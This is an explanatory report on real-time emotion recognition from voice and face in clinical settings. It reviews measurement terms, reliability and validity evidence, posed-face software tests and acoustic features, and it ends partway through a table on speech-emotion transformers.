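# Real-time emotion recognition from voice and face in clinical care: reliability, consent and crisis response

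## What emotion recognition measures and why clinics use it

Emotion recognition software infers a person's emotional state from signals such as facial movement or tone of voice. In clinical care, it analyzes data from therapy sessions, helpline calls or hospital stays, sometimes in real time, and gives staff a label, a score or an alarm.

Suppose a therapist opens a video session by asking how the week went, and the patient says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. Beside the patient's picture, a distress score rises from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Distress here means the intensity of unpleasant emotional activation. The therapist now has to decide whether to ask again.

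The scene combines two real projects. *CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the flat "I'm fine" as an example of a voice that contradicts the words. It tested whether audio language models, which take in sound as well as text, could rate distress on such a five-point scale. The tests were offline and used recordings of role-played therapy in which an actor, trainee or clinician played the patient. The screen resembles the counsellor's tablet display in *PsyCounAssist* (Liu, Xu and Sun, 2025), which has a bar that turns blue for sad, green for neutral and yellow for positive, arrows for the trend, and a pop-up that appears when sadness persists or the mood shifts abruptly.

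When the system has only speech to analyze, Liu and colleagues' rule changes "neutral" to "sad" whenever the speech model gives sadness any probability above zero. Classifiers of this kind normally give every option some probability, so the green bar would hardly ever appear under that rule. Liu and colleagues did not test the speech rule in their pilot, which used only pulse readings from 30 volunteers who watched clips chosen to sadden or relax them.

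### Where clinics want it

In the opening scene, emotion recognition gives a therapist feedback. The case for this use starts from the observation that emotion in the session matters to how treatment goes. *Validation and application of the Non-Verbal Behavior Analyzer* (Terhürne, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies in which patients who expressed stronger emotion tended to have better outcomes, though this correlation does not show whether expressing emotion caused the improvement.

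Crisis lines want help with triage (deciding which callers need the most urgent response). A counsellor on the phone cannot see the caller, who is usually anonymous and may never ring again. In *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings of real calls to a hotline in northwest China to separate high-risk from low-risk callers by sound alone. They analysed the calls after they had ended.

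On hospital wards, the aim is to alert staff when a patient becomes agitated. Staff usually assess agitation in people with dementia from carers' reports, which depend on memory and on the carer's own state of mind. Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings*, gave ten inpatients a sensor wristband and analysed their movements on ward cameras, so that software could raise such an alert. They blurred the faces and switched the sound off, so their system is related to emotion recognition from voice and face but is not an example of it.

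In this report, a "crisis plan" means the agreed steps that staff follow after a sign of acute danger, including who acts, how fast and with what authority. The term is clearer than "contingency management", which can also mean preparing for emergencies but in addiction treatment means rewarding verified behaviour, for instance with a voucher for each drug-free urine sample.

### Expression, emotion, condition, event

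A therapist could take a rising score to mean four different things: that the patient sounds upset, is upset, is depressed, or may attempt suicide tonight. The first is about expression, which an observer can see or hear, such as a furrowed brow or a flat tone. The second is about felt emotion, which is what the patient experiences. The third is about a clinical condition, a pattern of symptoms that lasts for weeks or longer. The fourth is about a dangerous event at a particular time, and most people with depression never attempt suicide. Each of the four needs separate evidence that software can detect it.

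In ordinary life, people's expressions don't always match their emotions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that people smile to hide anger at a boss. People also feel things that they never show, and psychologists have long disputed how much a face reveals. In one clip from Hu and colleagues' collection, a therapist asks a patient to rate their anxiety about an imagined situation, starting a car. The patient laughs and answers "That's a nine" in a steady voice. The reference label for that moment is 1, calm. Both numbers may be right, since the patient is rating the imagined situation and the label rates how the patient sounds. A score is hard to use if it isn't clear which of the two it estimates.

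Facial emotion can be an unreliable guide to a patient's condition. Terhürne and colleagues ran face-analysis software over recorded sessions of 128 outpatients. Patients whose faces showed more unpleasant emotion reported somewhat more anxiety symptoms on a questionnaire, but not more depression symptoms. The researchers suggest this may be because depression goes with reserved expression. Software that detects visible unpleasant emotion could therefore miss depressed patients.

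The evidence on predicting an event such as suicide from a patient's condition is larger and more discouraging, although it does not come from voices or faces. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that mostly used health records. The algorithms identified between 45% and 82% of later cases, depending on the outcome and the study design, and Spittal and colleagues judged them too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Because suicide is rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

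Su and colleagues' hotline models classify callers by something between a condition and an event. They counted a caller as "high-risk" if the caller had suicidal thoughts with a plan and was acting on it or preparing to act within 72 hours, or had recently made an attempt. Trained listeners judged this from the recording. Models trained on these labels can at best reproduce the listeners' judgement, and the labels don't include what the callers did next.

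Slow speech may come from anxiety, pain, medication, tiredness or speaking a second language. For this reason, Noimann-Zander (2026), a technology founder, wants clinics to record the observed signal, the software's inference and the clinician's conclusion separately, so that a later reader of the file can tell a slow answer from a guess about its cause (*When healthcare AI infers distress, providers need rules*, opinion piece).

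### Categories and scales

Developers describe emotion in one of two ways. The older way is to sort it into categories, most often the six that *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) identifies as the most studied: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. But in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), people who watched 2,185 evocative videos reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) also lists jealousy, envy and regret among the emotions that appear to have no facial expression of their own, which leaves a camera little to detect.

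Clinical products often use even fewer categories. *Reliability, validity, and correlates of an AI voice emotion recognition app* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a Taiwanese voice app on nurses. The app divides every recording among anger, fear, happiness and sadness, and the four percentages add up to 100% even when the speaker feels little emotion.

The alternative is to score emotion on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Terhürne and colleagues score both from −1 to +1, where an arousal of −1 is a drowsy state and +1 is strong agitation. Fear has low valence and high arousal, while quiet sadness is low on both. Hu and colleagues' raters scored distress on a single scale that combines the two, rising from "calm, at ease" through growing "emotional activation" to "overwhelmed". This scale suits a sobbing patient better than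 a withdrawn one. A patient who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice shows little activation, so a score that follows activation could fall just when a therapist would start to worry.

### Where the reference labels come from

To train or test an emotion recognition system, researchers need a reference label, which is a rating they compare with the system's output. The label can come from the patient, an observer or another model.

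Self-report is the only one of these with direct access to the feeling. But patients normally fill in the questionnaire after the session, and *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (Hallmen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) objects that this reduces a long, changing process to one judgement from memory. Patients may also hold back, including about suicidal thoughts, where accurate answers matter most. *A Smartphone-Based Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (2026) names social desirability and reluctance to disclose as weaknesses of self-reports of these thoughts.

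Observers can rate a recording moment by moment, but training them takes time. Terhürne and colleagues gave their four raters 30 hours of training before coding began. Observers can also rate only the emotions that patients express outwardly. The face software in that study learned from the observers' ratings, and its output correlated with therapists' impressions of some of the patients' emotions but had no significant correlation with the patients' own ratings. Terhürne and colleagues argue that self-report is a doubtful standard because patients with mental disorders often struggle to perceive their own emotions. They may be right, but software that had learned to judge appearances would be expected to produce the same result.

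Dawel and colleagues argue that recordings of actors don't avoid the difficulty, even though the instruction to the actor supplies the label. A posed face has no matching inner emotion behind it, so a test on posed faces can show whether viewers agree with one another but not whether they are correct.

Labels from another model are cheap and increasingly common. Hu and colleagues used a commercial audio model to describe the patient's state in each of 1,802 turns of speech, and a second program matched each description to the nearest of five definitions. Five experts then rated 194 of the clips, and their consensus was within one point of the machine label on 81.4% of them. This is a loose test of agreement, because on a five-point scale a constant answer of 3 is within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. If the labelling model and the tested model make the same error, the test will also count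 that error as a success.

### The measures

Some measures apply to yes-or-no decisions. For example, a system might screen 100 recorded calls, 20 of them from high-risk callers. If it flags 25 calls and 15 of those are from high-risk callers, it has missed 5 high-risk callers, raised 10 false alarms and correctly left 70 calls unflagged.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the system gets right | (15 + 70) / 100 = 85% |
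| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of real cases that it flags | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | 70 / 80 = 87.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are real cases | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| F1 | Twice the true alarms, divided by that same number plus false alarms plus missed cases | 30 / (30 + 10 + 5) = 0.67 |

Accuracy is the easiest figure to misread. The best model by F1 in *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (2026) had an accuracy of 0.96, but its F1 was 0.29 and its sensitivity was 0.30, meaning it missed seven in ten of the adolescents it was meant to find. Judging by the published figures, roughly 27 in every 1,000 adolescents were real cases, so a program that never flagged anyone would have had an accuracy of about 0.97.

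Scores on a scale need other measures. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Terhürne and colleagues' best face model reached 0.37 for valence and 0.44 for arousal against human coders in the test sample, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in the coders' ratings unexplained. Correlation misses constant errors, so a system that rated every patient exactly one point too high could still score 1. Mean absolute error, the average gap between output and label, includes those errors. If the labels are 2, 3 and 5 and the system answers 3 each time, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2 and the mean is 1. Hu and colleagues' best result was a mean absolute error of 0.720, nearly three-quarters of a step on their five-point scale.

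Raters also need checking, and kappa measures how far two of them agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 90 calls in 100 and chance alone would give 60, kappa is (90 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 0.75. Su and colleagues report 0.771 for their hotline raters, on a sample of ten recordings. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works for any number of raters and for ordered scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Hu and colleagues' five experts reached only 0.439, which means their disagreement was more than half of what chance would have produced, even though they had the same clips, transcripts and definitions. Labels of that quality limit how precisely any system can be shown to estimate distress.

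Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two measurements of the same people or material at different times. Listeners who labelled the same acted speech twice for *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (2018) agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.70 to 0.76. Measurements of the voice itself were less consistent in *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults* (2024), which reports reliabilities from −0.06 to 0.97 for different features of speech. From a single sample, only pitch reached 0.75, a common threshold for "good", so a two-word answer such as "I'm fine" gives little basis for a score.

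### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A reliable measurement can still be wrong, as when a bathroom scale always reads five kilos too heavy.

Huang and colleagues' study of the Taiwanese voice app shows that a tool can give consistent results without closely matching standard questionnaires. They had 349 nurses, who were volunteers rather than patients, talk to a phone for at least a minute about the previous day. Thirty of them repeated the test three weeks later, and the test-retest reliability was 0.73 to 0.80. The app's correlations with standard questionnaires were lower, at 0.41 to 0.47. Some of those comparisons also matched an emotion with a condition, since the questionnaire for sadness was a depression inventory and the one for fear was a stress scale.

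The good reliability figure may partly reflect lasting traits, such as a cheerful temperament or the sound of a person's voice. The nurses were describing different days, three weeks apart, and a measure of passing emotion should change when the emotion does.

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring an emotion from a face. The emotion must regularly produce the facial movement (they call this reliability), other states must not produce it, the link must hold across situations and populations, and the inference must be valid. They found a large literature on the first three conditions, but they write that validity is almost never addressed.

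## Estimating emotion from the face

Software that estimates emotion from video usually works in four steps. It finds the face in each frame, locates landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, describes what the face is doing, and converts that description into an emotion category or into scores for valence and arousal. Anyone with the video can check the first three steps, but the fourth is a claim about what the person feels, and psychologists still disagree about how well the face indicates that.

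### From pixels to movements

Keinert, Pistrosch and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos*, used the open-source program OpenFace for the early steps. It cropped the face from each frame to a square of 224 by 224 pixels. When OpenFace could not detect a face, the system reused the last image until a face reappeared. This is reasonable for a few missing frames in a short phone video, but it could cause serious errors in a therapy session. If a patient covered their face to cry, the software would keep scoring the expression from just before.

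The number of landmarks varies by product. The commercial program FaceReader uses about 500, runs a neural network on the same image in parallel, and then merges the two results (Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss, 2019, *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*).

For the third step, many systems estimate action units, the numbered muscle movements of the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Action unit 1 raises the inner brow, 4 lowers the brows, 12 pulls the lip corners up and 15 pulls them down. The coding system describes movements without naming emotions. According to Skiendziel and colleagues, learning to code by eye takes about 100 hours, and coding one minute of video takes up to two hours, which is too slow to use during a session. OpenFace estimates whether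 each of 18 action units is present and how strong 17 of them are, which gives 35 numbers per frame.

A neural network can instead learn its own description of the face. The network that Keinert and colleagues tested produced 2,048 numbers per frame, none of which had a meaning a person could state. Their best model built on action units found 52.9% of cases, averaged over 16 emotions, against 41.7% for the best model built on learned features. The researchers suspect that the learned features did worse because the network had not been tuned to their videos, so the result may not carry over to newer networks. In a clinic, action units also have the advantage that a therapist can check one, such as "brows lowered", against the recording.

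Software codes action units well under good conditions. Barrett and colleagues report more than 90% agreement with expert coders when the face is posed, well lit, unobstructed and turned to the camera. On everyday pictures, 38 programs in a 2017 contest scored below 83%, with F1 scores below 0.65. The F1 score is more informative because most action units are absent from most pictures. Software may have improved since then, but clinics still have to use it under everyday conditions.

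### Head turns, hands, masks, light and talk

A turned head hides part of the face and changes the distances between facial landmarks in the image, even if no muscle has moved. A hand over the mouth can make the software lose track of the face or guess at the covered features. A surgical mask leaves the brows and eyelids visible but covers the lip corners, so the software cannot use a downturned mouth to estimate sadness or a smile to estimate happiness. Dim light or light from the side makes the folds and wrinkles that reveal a movement harder to see, or adds shadows that resemble them.

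Talking is the hardest of these to avoid, because patients in therapy do it most of the time. Speech parts the lips (action unit 25) and drops the jaw (action unit 26), and a dropped jaw is also part of the textbook expression of surprise. Software that scores each frame separately therefore has little way to tell speech from surprise.

Some faces also look sad or cross at rest. FaceReader can correct for this by first recording the person's neutral expression, but in Skiendziel and colleagues' test the correction raised accuracy only from 79% to 80%.

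The way a program summarizes video can add errors. In the same study, the software took the highest value that each action unit reached in a clip, while human coders scored one still picture from the clip's peak. The software reported closed eyes in 355 of 480 clips and the coders in one, most likely because people blink. The software also reported downturned lip corners in 99 clips, compared with the coders' 38, and the coders agreed with only 37% of those detections. The different scoring methods must explain part of that gap, but a clinic would want to detect downturned lips accurately.

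### From movements to emotions

The traditional way to take the fourth step is to match the face against a list. Barrett and colleagues set out the usual one:

| Emotion | Expected movements | Action units |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Brows lowered, upper lids raised, lids and lips tightened | 4, 5, 7, 23 |
| Disgust | Upper lip raised | 10 |
| Fear | Brows and upper lids raised, or upper lids raised and lips stretched | 1, 2, 5, or 5, 20 |
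| Happiness | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up | 6, 12 |
| Sadness | Inner brows raised, brows lowered, lip corners pulled down, with a deeper fold beside the nose or a raised chin | 1, 4, 15, with 11 or 17 |
| Surprise | Brows and upper lids raised, jaw dropped | 1, 2, 5, 26 |

*The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies of reactions to consumer products, found that researchers converted action units into emotions inconsistently and sometimes against the system's own guidance. Newer software learns the conversion from labelled examples instead of using a fixed list, so its results depend on what the labellers believed about faces.

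Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review relies mainly on a 2018 meta-analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols to judge how regularly emotions produce the expected facial expressions. The meta-analysis covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31.

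There is much less evidence on how often the same faces appear without the emotion, because most studies never reported it. An alarm's reliability depends heavily on that rate. Barrett, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, and says they also scowl when concentrating. Suppose a patient is angry for 100 minutes out of 1,000 and scowls in 25 of them. If the patient also scowls in 5% of the other 900 minutes, that adds 45 minutes of scowling, and the patient is angry in only 25 of the 70 scowling minutes, or 36%. If the patient scowls in 1% of the other minutes instead, the share is 25 of 34, or 74%. In both cases, software that detected every scowl perfectly would still miss 75 of the 100 angry minutes.

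Some studies have found large gaps between what people feel and what their faces show. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted that smile better than how happy the fighter felt. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which people watched the axe scene from *The Shining*. Eleven reported surprise, but none of them showed the textbook expression for it.

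Defenders of the older theory explain such cases by saying that each emotion has a typical expression, which people then suppress, exaggerate or adapt to local manners. Barrett and colleagues reply that the variation is too large for that, and that the faces in the list are better described as Western stereotypes. They accept that faces carry meaning, but object to inferring a feeling from the face alone, without considering the situation, which they call "at best incomplete".

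### The reply from Cowen and Keltner

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and their colleagues think that earlier research looked for too few emotions in too few people. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, they argue that the six standard emotions capture less than a third of the variation in people's emotional responses, so a weak link between the six textbook expressions and the words for those emotions is little evidence about faces in general. Cowen works at Hume AI, which develops emotion recognition, and several co-authors work at Google.

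In one study, volunteers filmed themselves by webcam while watching short videos, then chose from 34 emotions to describe what they felt. The study collected 45,231 recorded reactions. Human raters and a neural network described the expressions, and a statistical model used those descriptions to predict the emotions each video evoked. The analysis took place after the recordings.

When the researchers averaged the expressions of many viewers, they predicted the average viewer's feelings well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. When they used one viewer's recording, the correlation fell to 0.26 and 0.14. Squaring these correlations shows that a single face accounted for about 7% of the variation in the American ratings and 2% in the Japanese. Part of the shortfall reflects people who reacted differently from the average viewer.

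The researchers' formula shows how much averaging across people helps. If one person's recording captures a share *s* of the variation in the group's average expression, then *N* people's recordings averaged together capture *Ns* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*s*). For American viewers *s* was 0.145, so ten of them would capture 1.45 / 2.305, or 63%. An advertiser can test a film on ten people or a thousand, but a therapist is assessing one patient. More footage of that patient doesn't solve the problem in the same way, because a habit such as laughing when nervous will appear in every recording.

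More encouragingly for clinics, about 70% of the variation in feelings that expressions could explain was specific to the individual, so people's feelings matched their own expressions more closely than other people's. The researchers couldn't say how accurate a personal reading would be, because they didn't know how consistently people rated their own feelings. They also found that facial expressions separated 12 groups of emotions rather than all 21 that people reported. Sadness shared a group with anger, and joy with relief.

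Work since the 2019 review supports both sides, partly because they have measured different things. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found 28 kinds of expression with a dependable meaning in at least one of the countries or languages it studied. For 12 emotion concepts, including anger, fear and sadness, the meanings matched in all six countries. This is strong evidence about how people interpret faces, but it doesn't show that the person making the expression has the feeling. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* studied photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate consistency, and viewers judged the same photograph differently once they knew the scenario. *From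 seeing to showing* observes that the field has long studied how people perceive expressions more than how they produce them, although clinics need to know about production.

The two sides are closer on the practical question than their papers suggest. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues write that their results don't support the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of an underlying emotion. Their remaining disagreement with Barrett's side is largely about culture. They found that a model trained on American faces failed completely on Japanese ones until they adjusted for how strongly people in each country move their faces, after which it worked fairly well. They take this as a sign that the meanings are shared and only the intensity differs.

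### What a clinic needs to be true

Most of this dispute doesn't matter to a clinic. A therapist doesn't need to know whether the scowl evolved to signal anger, whether people everywhere share it, or whether there are 6 emotions or 21. For a distress score, fear and anger can look the same, as long as both look different from calm.

How much a system needs to get right depends on what it reports to staff. If it reports only that the patient's brows have been lowered for most of the past ten minutes, the first three steps have to work, and the therapist interprets the result. If it reports distress, the score has to rise and fall with this patient's distress under the lighting and during the conversation of a real session, and the developer has to know how often it errs in each direction. The requirements are strictest when a clinic treats a low score as reassurance, because distress would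 then have to show on the face nearly every time. The 22% average is far below that. It refers to textbook expressions, and software that learned a patient's own signs might do better, but a developer would have to demonstrate it.

### Tests on posed faces

The 2019 test of FaceReader 7 is dated, but it shows how favourable the conditions of a standard test can be. Skiendziel and colleagues filmed 80 young adults in front of a blue screen, with a lamp on either side, as they copied reference photographs of six emotions. Each had a mirror to practise with, and an experimenter asked for another try if the copy was poor. The software named the right emotion in about 80% of 480 clips. It was right on every happy face but on only about half of the fearful faces, and it labelled a third of all fearful faces surprised. It also labelled 17.5% of the disgusted faces happy. Fear and surprise share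 three action units, as the table above shows, which explains why the software confused them.

The researchers left the "neutral" score out of this comparison because every clip began and ended with a neutral face. The comparison therefore tested only how well the software identified which emotion a face showed. A clinic usually needs to know first whether the face shows any emotion.

Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026) evaluated the Kokoro Sensor in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*. This commercial program scores 21 expressions and seven emotions, and labels each video frame positive, neutral or negative. Its models were trained on more than 14 million videos from 90 countries. The study recruited 40 healthy Japanese adults with a median age of 21 and excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis. Participants held a neutral, a happy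 and a negative expression (such as sad, frustrated or disgusted) for 30 seconds each, then repeated all three half an hour later. The researchers used the label given to most frames as the software's answer.

| Comparison | Agreement with the instructed face (kappa) | Agreement between the two sessions (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| All three labels | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Positive or neutral | 0.83 | 0.85 |
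| Negative or neutral | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The bottom row shows the result relevant to distress. On a test with equal numbers of negative and neutral faces, a kappa of 0.15 corresponds to about 57 or 58 correct answers in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.37, so the result is compatible with guessing.

Kappa is a safer guide here than the study's second measure, which makes the software look much better. When the volunteers saw the software's result for their negative faces, 85% agreed that it fitted, and the researcher agreed in 70% of cases. Both were judging a result they had already seen, on a scale with no middle option, and the researcher also knew which face each volunteer had been told to make.

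The task may explain some of the failure. Holding a sad face for 30 seconds without relaxing is hard, and the volunteers were in a good mood. For the same reasons, people may have posed differently the second time, so the design can't show how much of the low agreement between sessions came from them and how much from unstable software. Yoshihara and colleagues conclude that the program should assist clinicians and not be used alone. Based on these figures, it could help them notice a smile but would hardly help them detect distress.

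Keinert and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. They collected 14,412 selfie videos from 63 people, mostly students, during stress-reduction training in a laboratory. In each video, the participant held the phone, moved freely and acted out one of 16 emotions that psychotherapists consider useful, such as anxiety, pride or tranquillity, while saying a set sentence. The researchers tested their best model on 3,018 videos of 13 women who were not in its training data, and showed the same videos, without sound, to three psychology students.

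| Task | Software | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative emotion | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Which of 16 emotions | 54.2% | 85.9% |

The software separated positive from negative emotions as well as people did, but this test, like FaceReader's, had no neutral faces. Every video showed somebody performing an emotion. Telling performed joy from performed anger is much easier than telling a slightly unhappy face from a blank one, so the software may do less well in a clinic.

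Accuracy across the 16 emotions was 54.2%, far above the 6% or so expected from guessing but, as the researchers say, far too low for an app that responds to what it detects. Their figures for each emotion, from 59.0% for disgust to 90.9% for anxiety, are easy to misread because they average sensitivity and specificity. With 16 options, software rarely assigns any one emotion to a face wrongly, so specificity is close to 100%. An average of 59% for disgust therefore means that the software found only about a fifth of the disgusted faces.

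The test's design may partly explain why the students did better than the software. Everyone who acted a given emotion said the same sentence, so the students could have identified the emotion by lip-reading. They also saw whole videos, while the software got only the seconds around the speech. The set sentences could have helped the software too, if it learned the mouth movements of each phrase instead of the facial expressions. Keinert and colleagues expect newer kinds of network to do better than theirs, so 54.2% may not be the limit of what software can do.

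### The patient who hides distress

All three tests used posed faces, and performance is lower on spontaneous expressions. Keinert and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Krumhuber and others in which a commercial program recognized 69.8% of posed expressions and 45.5% of spontaneous ones. Human observers fell from 62.0% to 39.4%. Because accuracy dropped by about the same amount for both, much of the difficulty is probably that spontaneous expressions show less than posed ones.

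Distress is even harder to detect when a patient hides it. People who pose sadness are trying to make it recognizable, so a test on posed faces can't measure how often the software would miss hidden distress, however high the score.

Even a system that detects smiles accurately can misjudge how a patient feels. The Kokoro Sensor was best at telling happy faces from neutral ones, but a patient may smile through a bad week. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* mentions an experiment in which a frustrating task made participants smile, as a delightful one did. People also hide their feelings for weaker reasons than fear of being sent to hospital. In pilot versions of Cowen and Keltner's study, some participants said they had held back their reactions while merely watching videos in front of a webcam, and the researchers then added an instruction to be expressive.

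Signs of hidden distress may lie outside the face. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1980s in which preschool children received a beautifully wrapped but disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses. In front of the giver, they smiled and said thank you, but they also looked down, slumped and made unhappy remarks about the gift. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, make the general point that people express emotion with the whole body and in context.

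To find out whether software can detect concealed distress, researchers would have to film patients in ordinary sessions and, soon afterwards, have them privately rate their distress at particular moments. They would then count how often the software's score was low when the patient's rating was high. Some patients would still hide their distress in the private ratings.

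## Estimating emotion from the voice

Software can still analyze a patient's voice when they turn away from the camera, cover their face or call by phone. Speech carries both words and paralinguistic cues, which are everything else it conveys, such as pitch, pace, pauses, trembling and sobbing. Software can use either, and some systems that receive only sound still pick up the words. Which cues a system uses matters when the two conflict, as when a patient says "I'm fine" in a flat voice.

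### Measured features

The older approach uses features that phoneticians can define. Software cuts a recording into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long, measures these features in each slice, and summarizes the measurements over the whole recording.

| Feature | What it captures | Usual change as arousal rises |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How fast the vocal folds vibrate | Rises and varies more |
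| Loudness | How strong the sound is | Rises |
| Pace | Syllables or words per second | Speeds up |
| Pauses | How often and how long the speaker is silent | Fewer and shorter |
| Jitter | How much one vibration differs in length from the next | Mixed: trembling raises it, loud speech can lower it |
| Shimmer | How much one vibration differs in strength from the next | Mixed, for the same reasons |
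| Harmonic-to-noise ratio | How much of the sound is clear tone and how much is breath or hoarseness | Mixed |
| Spectral coefficients | How the sound's energy spreads from low to high frequencies | More energy at high frequencies |

The physical effects of arousal explain most of the right-hand column. Arousal tightens muscles, including those that stretch the vocal folds, and tighter folds vibrate faster, which raises the pitch. Harder breathing makes the voice louder, and the folds close more abruptly, which adds energy at high frequencies. *UDDETTS* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a speech synthesizer with adjustable emotion settings, where the arousal setting correlated with the pitch and energy of the output.

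These changes also have other causes. A patient who has just run up the stairs, or who is talking over a noisy fan, will be louder too. People's ordinary voices also differ a great deal. Men typically speak at around 120 vibrations per second and women at around 200, so raw pitch is a better guide to who is speaking than to how they feel. If software has earlier recordings of a patient, it can compare the patient's current speech with those.

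Measuring jitter and shimmer also requires a clean recording. At 200 vibrations per second, each vibration lasts 5 milliseconds, so a jitter of 1% is a difference of 0.05 milliseconds, which background noise can easily hide.

Some feature sets contain thousands of measurements. The extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (eGeMAPS) is deliberately small and describes each clip with 88 numbers, such as the average pitch and how much the loudness varied. As with action units, a therapist can check a result against the recording. However, averages discard the order of events, and one sob in a minute of steady speech may barely change them.

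### Learned representations

A neural network can instead learn its own description of speech. The best-known example is wav2vec 2.0 (2020), which learns to predict short hidden stretches of a recording from the surrounding sound. This requires no labels, so developers can train the network on tens of thousands of hours of speech. They then average its output over a clip, add a small final layer, and train that layer on clips labeled with emotions. They can leave the rest of the network unchanged ("frozen") or train it too ("fine-tuned").

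Learned descriptions of the voice work better than measured features in most tests, though, as with the face, nobody can say what the individual numbers mean. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, trained 43 audio models from different periods on the same data and found diminishing returns after networks of this type arrived.

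### Why arousal is easier to hear than valence

Researchers usually score arousal and valence estimates with the concordance correlation coefficient. It resembles ordinary correlation but also penalizes constant errors:

2*ρs*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the software's scores and the reference labels, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations (how widely each set spreads), and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their averages. If both standard deviations were one point, software that rated every patient one point too high would have a concordance of 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67, even though its scores correlated perfectly with the labels.

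In *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability*, Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen (2026) used this measure on FinnAffect, a collection of clips of people speaking freely in interviews and donated recordings. They tested their models offline on 2,000 clips, averaging about four seconds, that five listeners had rated.

| Information given to the model | Arousal | Valence |
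|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS features | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Learned audio features | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Both kinds of audio feature | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Transcript only | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Best mix of audio, transcript and the listeners' rating on the other scale | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The software estimated arousal fairly well from the sound alone, and adding the transcript barely improved the estimate. Valence was hard to estimate from either the sound or the transcript. The 0.43 in the bottom row overstates how well the software would do in a clinic, because that model also received the listeners' arousal ratings, which a clinic would not have.

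The physical effects of arousal on the voice help to explain why it is easier to estimate than valence. Joy and anger both tend to make a voice louder and higher, while calm and sadness both tend to make it quieter and slower. A laugh or a sob reveals valence, but most four-second clips contain neither. This is a problem for clinics, which need valence more than arousal because excitement and panic require different responses.

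On MSP-Podcast, a large collection of English podcast clips that is a standard benchmark, the gap between arousal and valence looks much smaller. The system that won a 2025 competition on this dataset, described in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025), scored 0.68 for arousal and 0.64 for valence. It included a model that processed a transcript, but systems that receive only sound have also scored well on valence, and a 2022 experiment helps explain how.

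In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) tested a wav2vec 2.0 model that they had fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast. They transcribed the test clips, had a speech synthesizer read the transcripts in a neutral voice, and ran the model on the synthesized speech, where any remaining emotion had to come from the words.

| Test material | Arousal | Valence |
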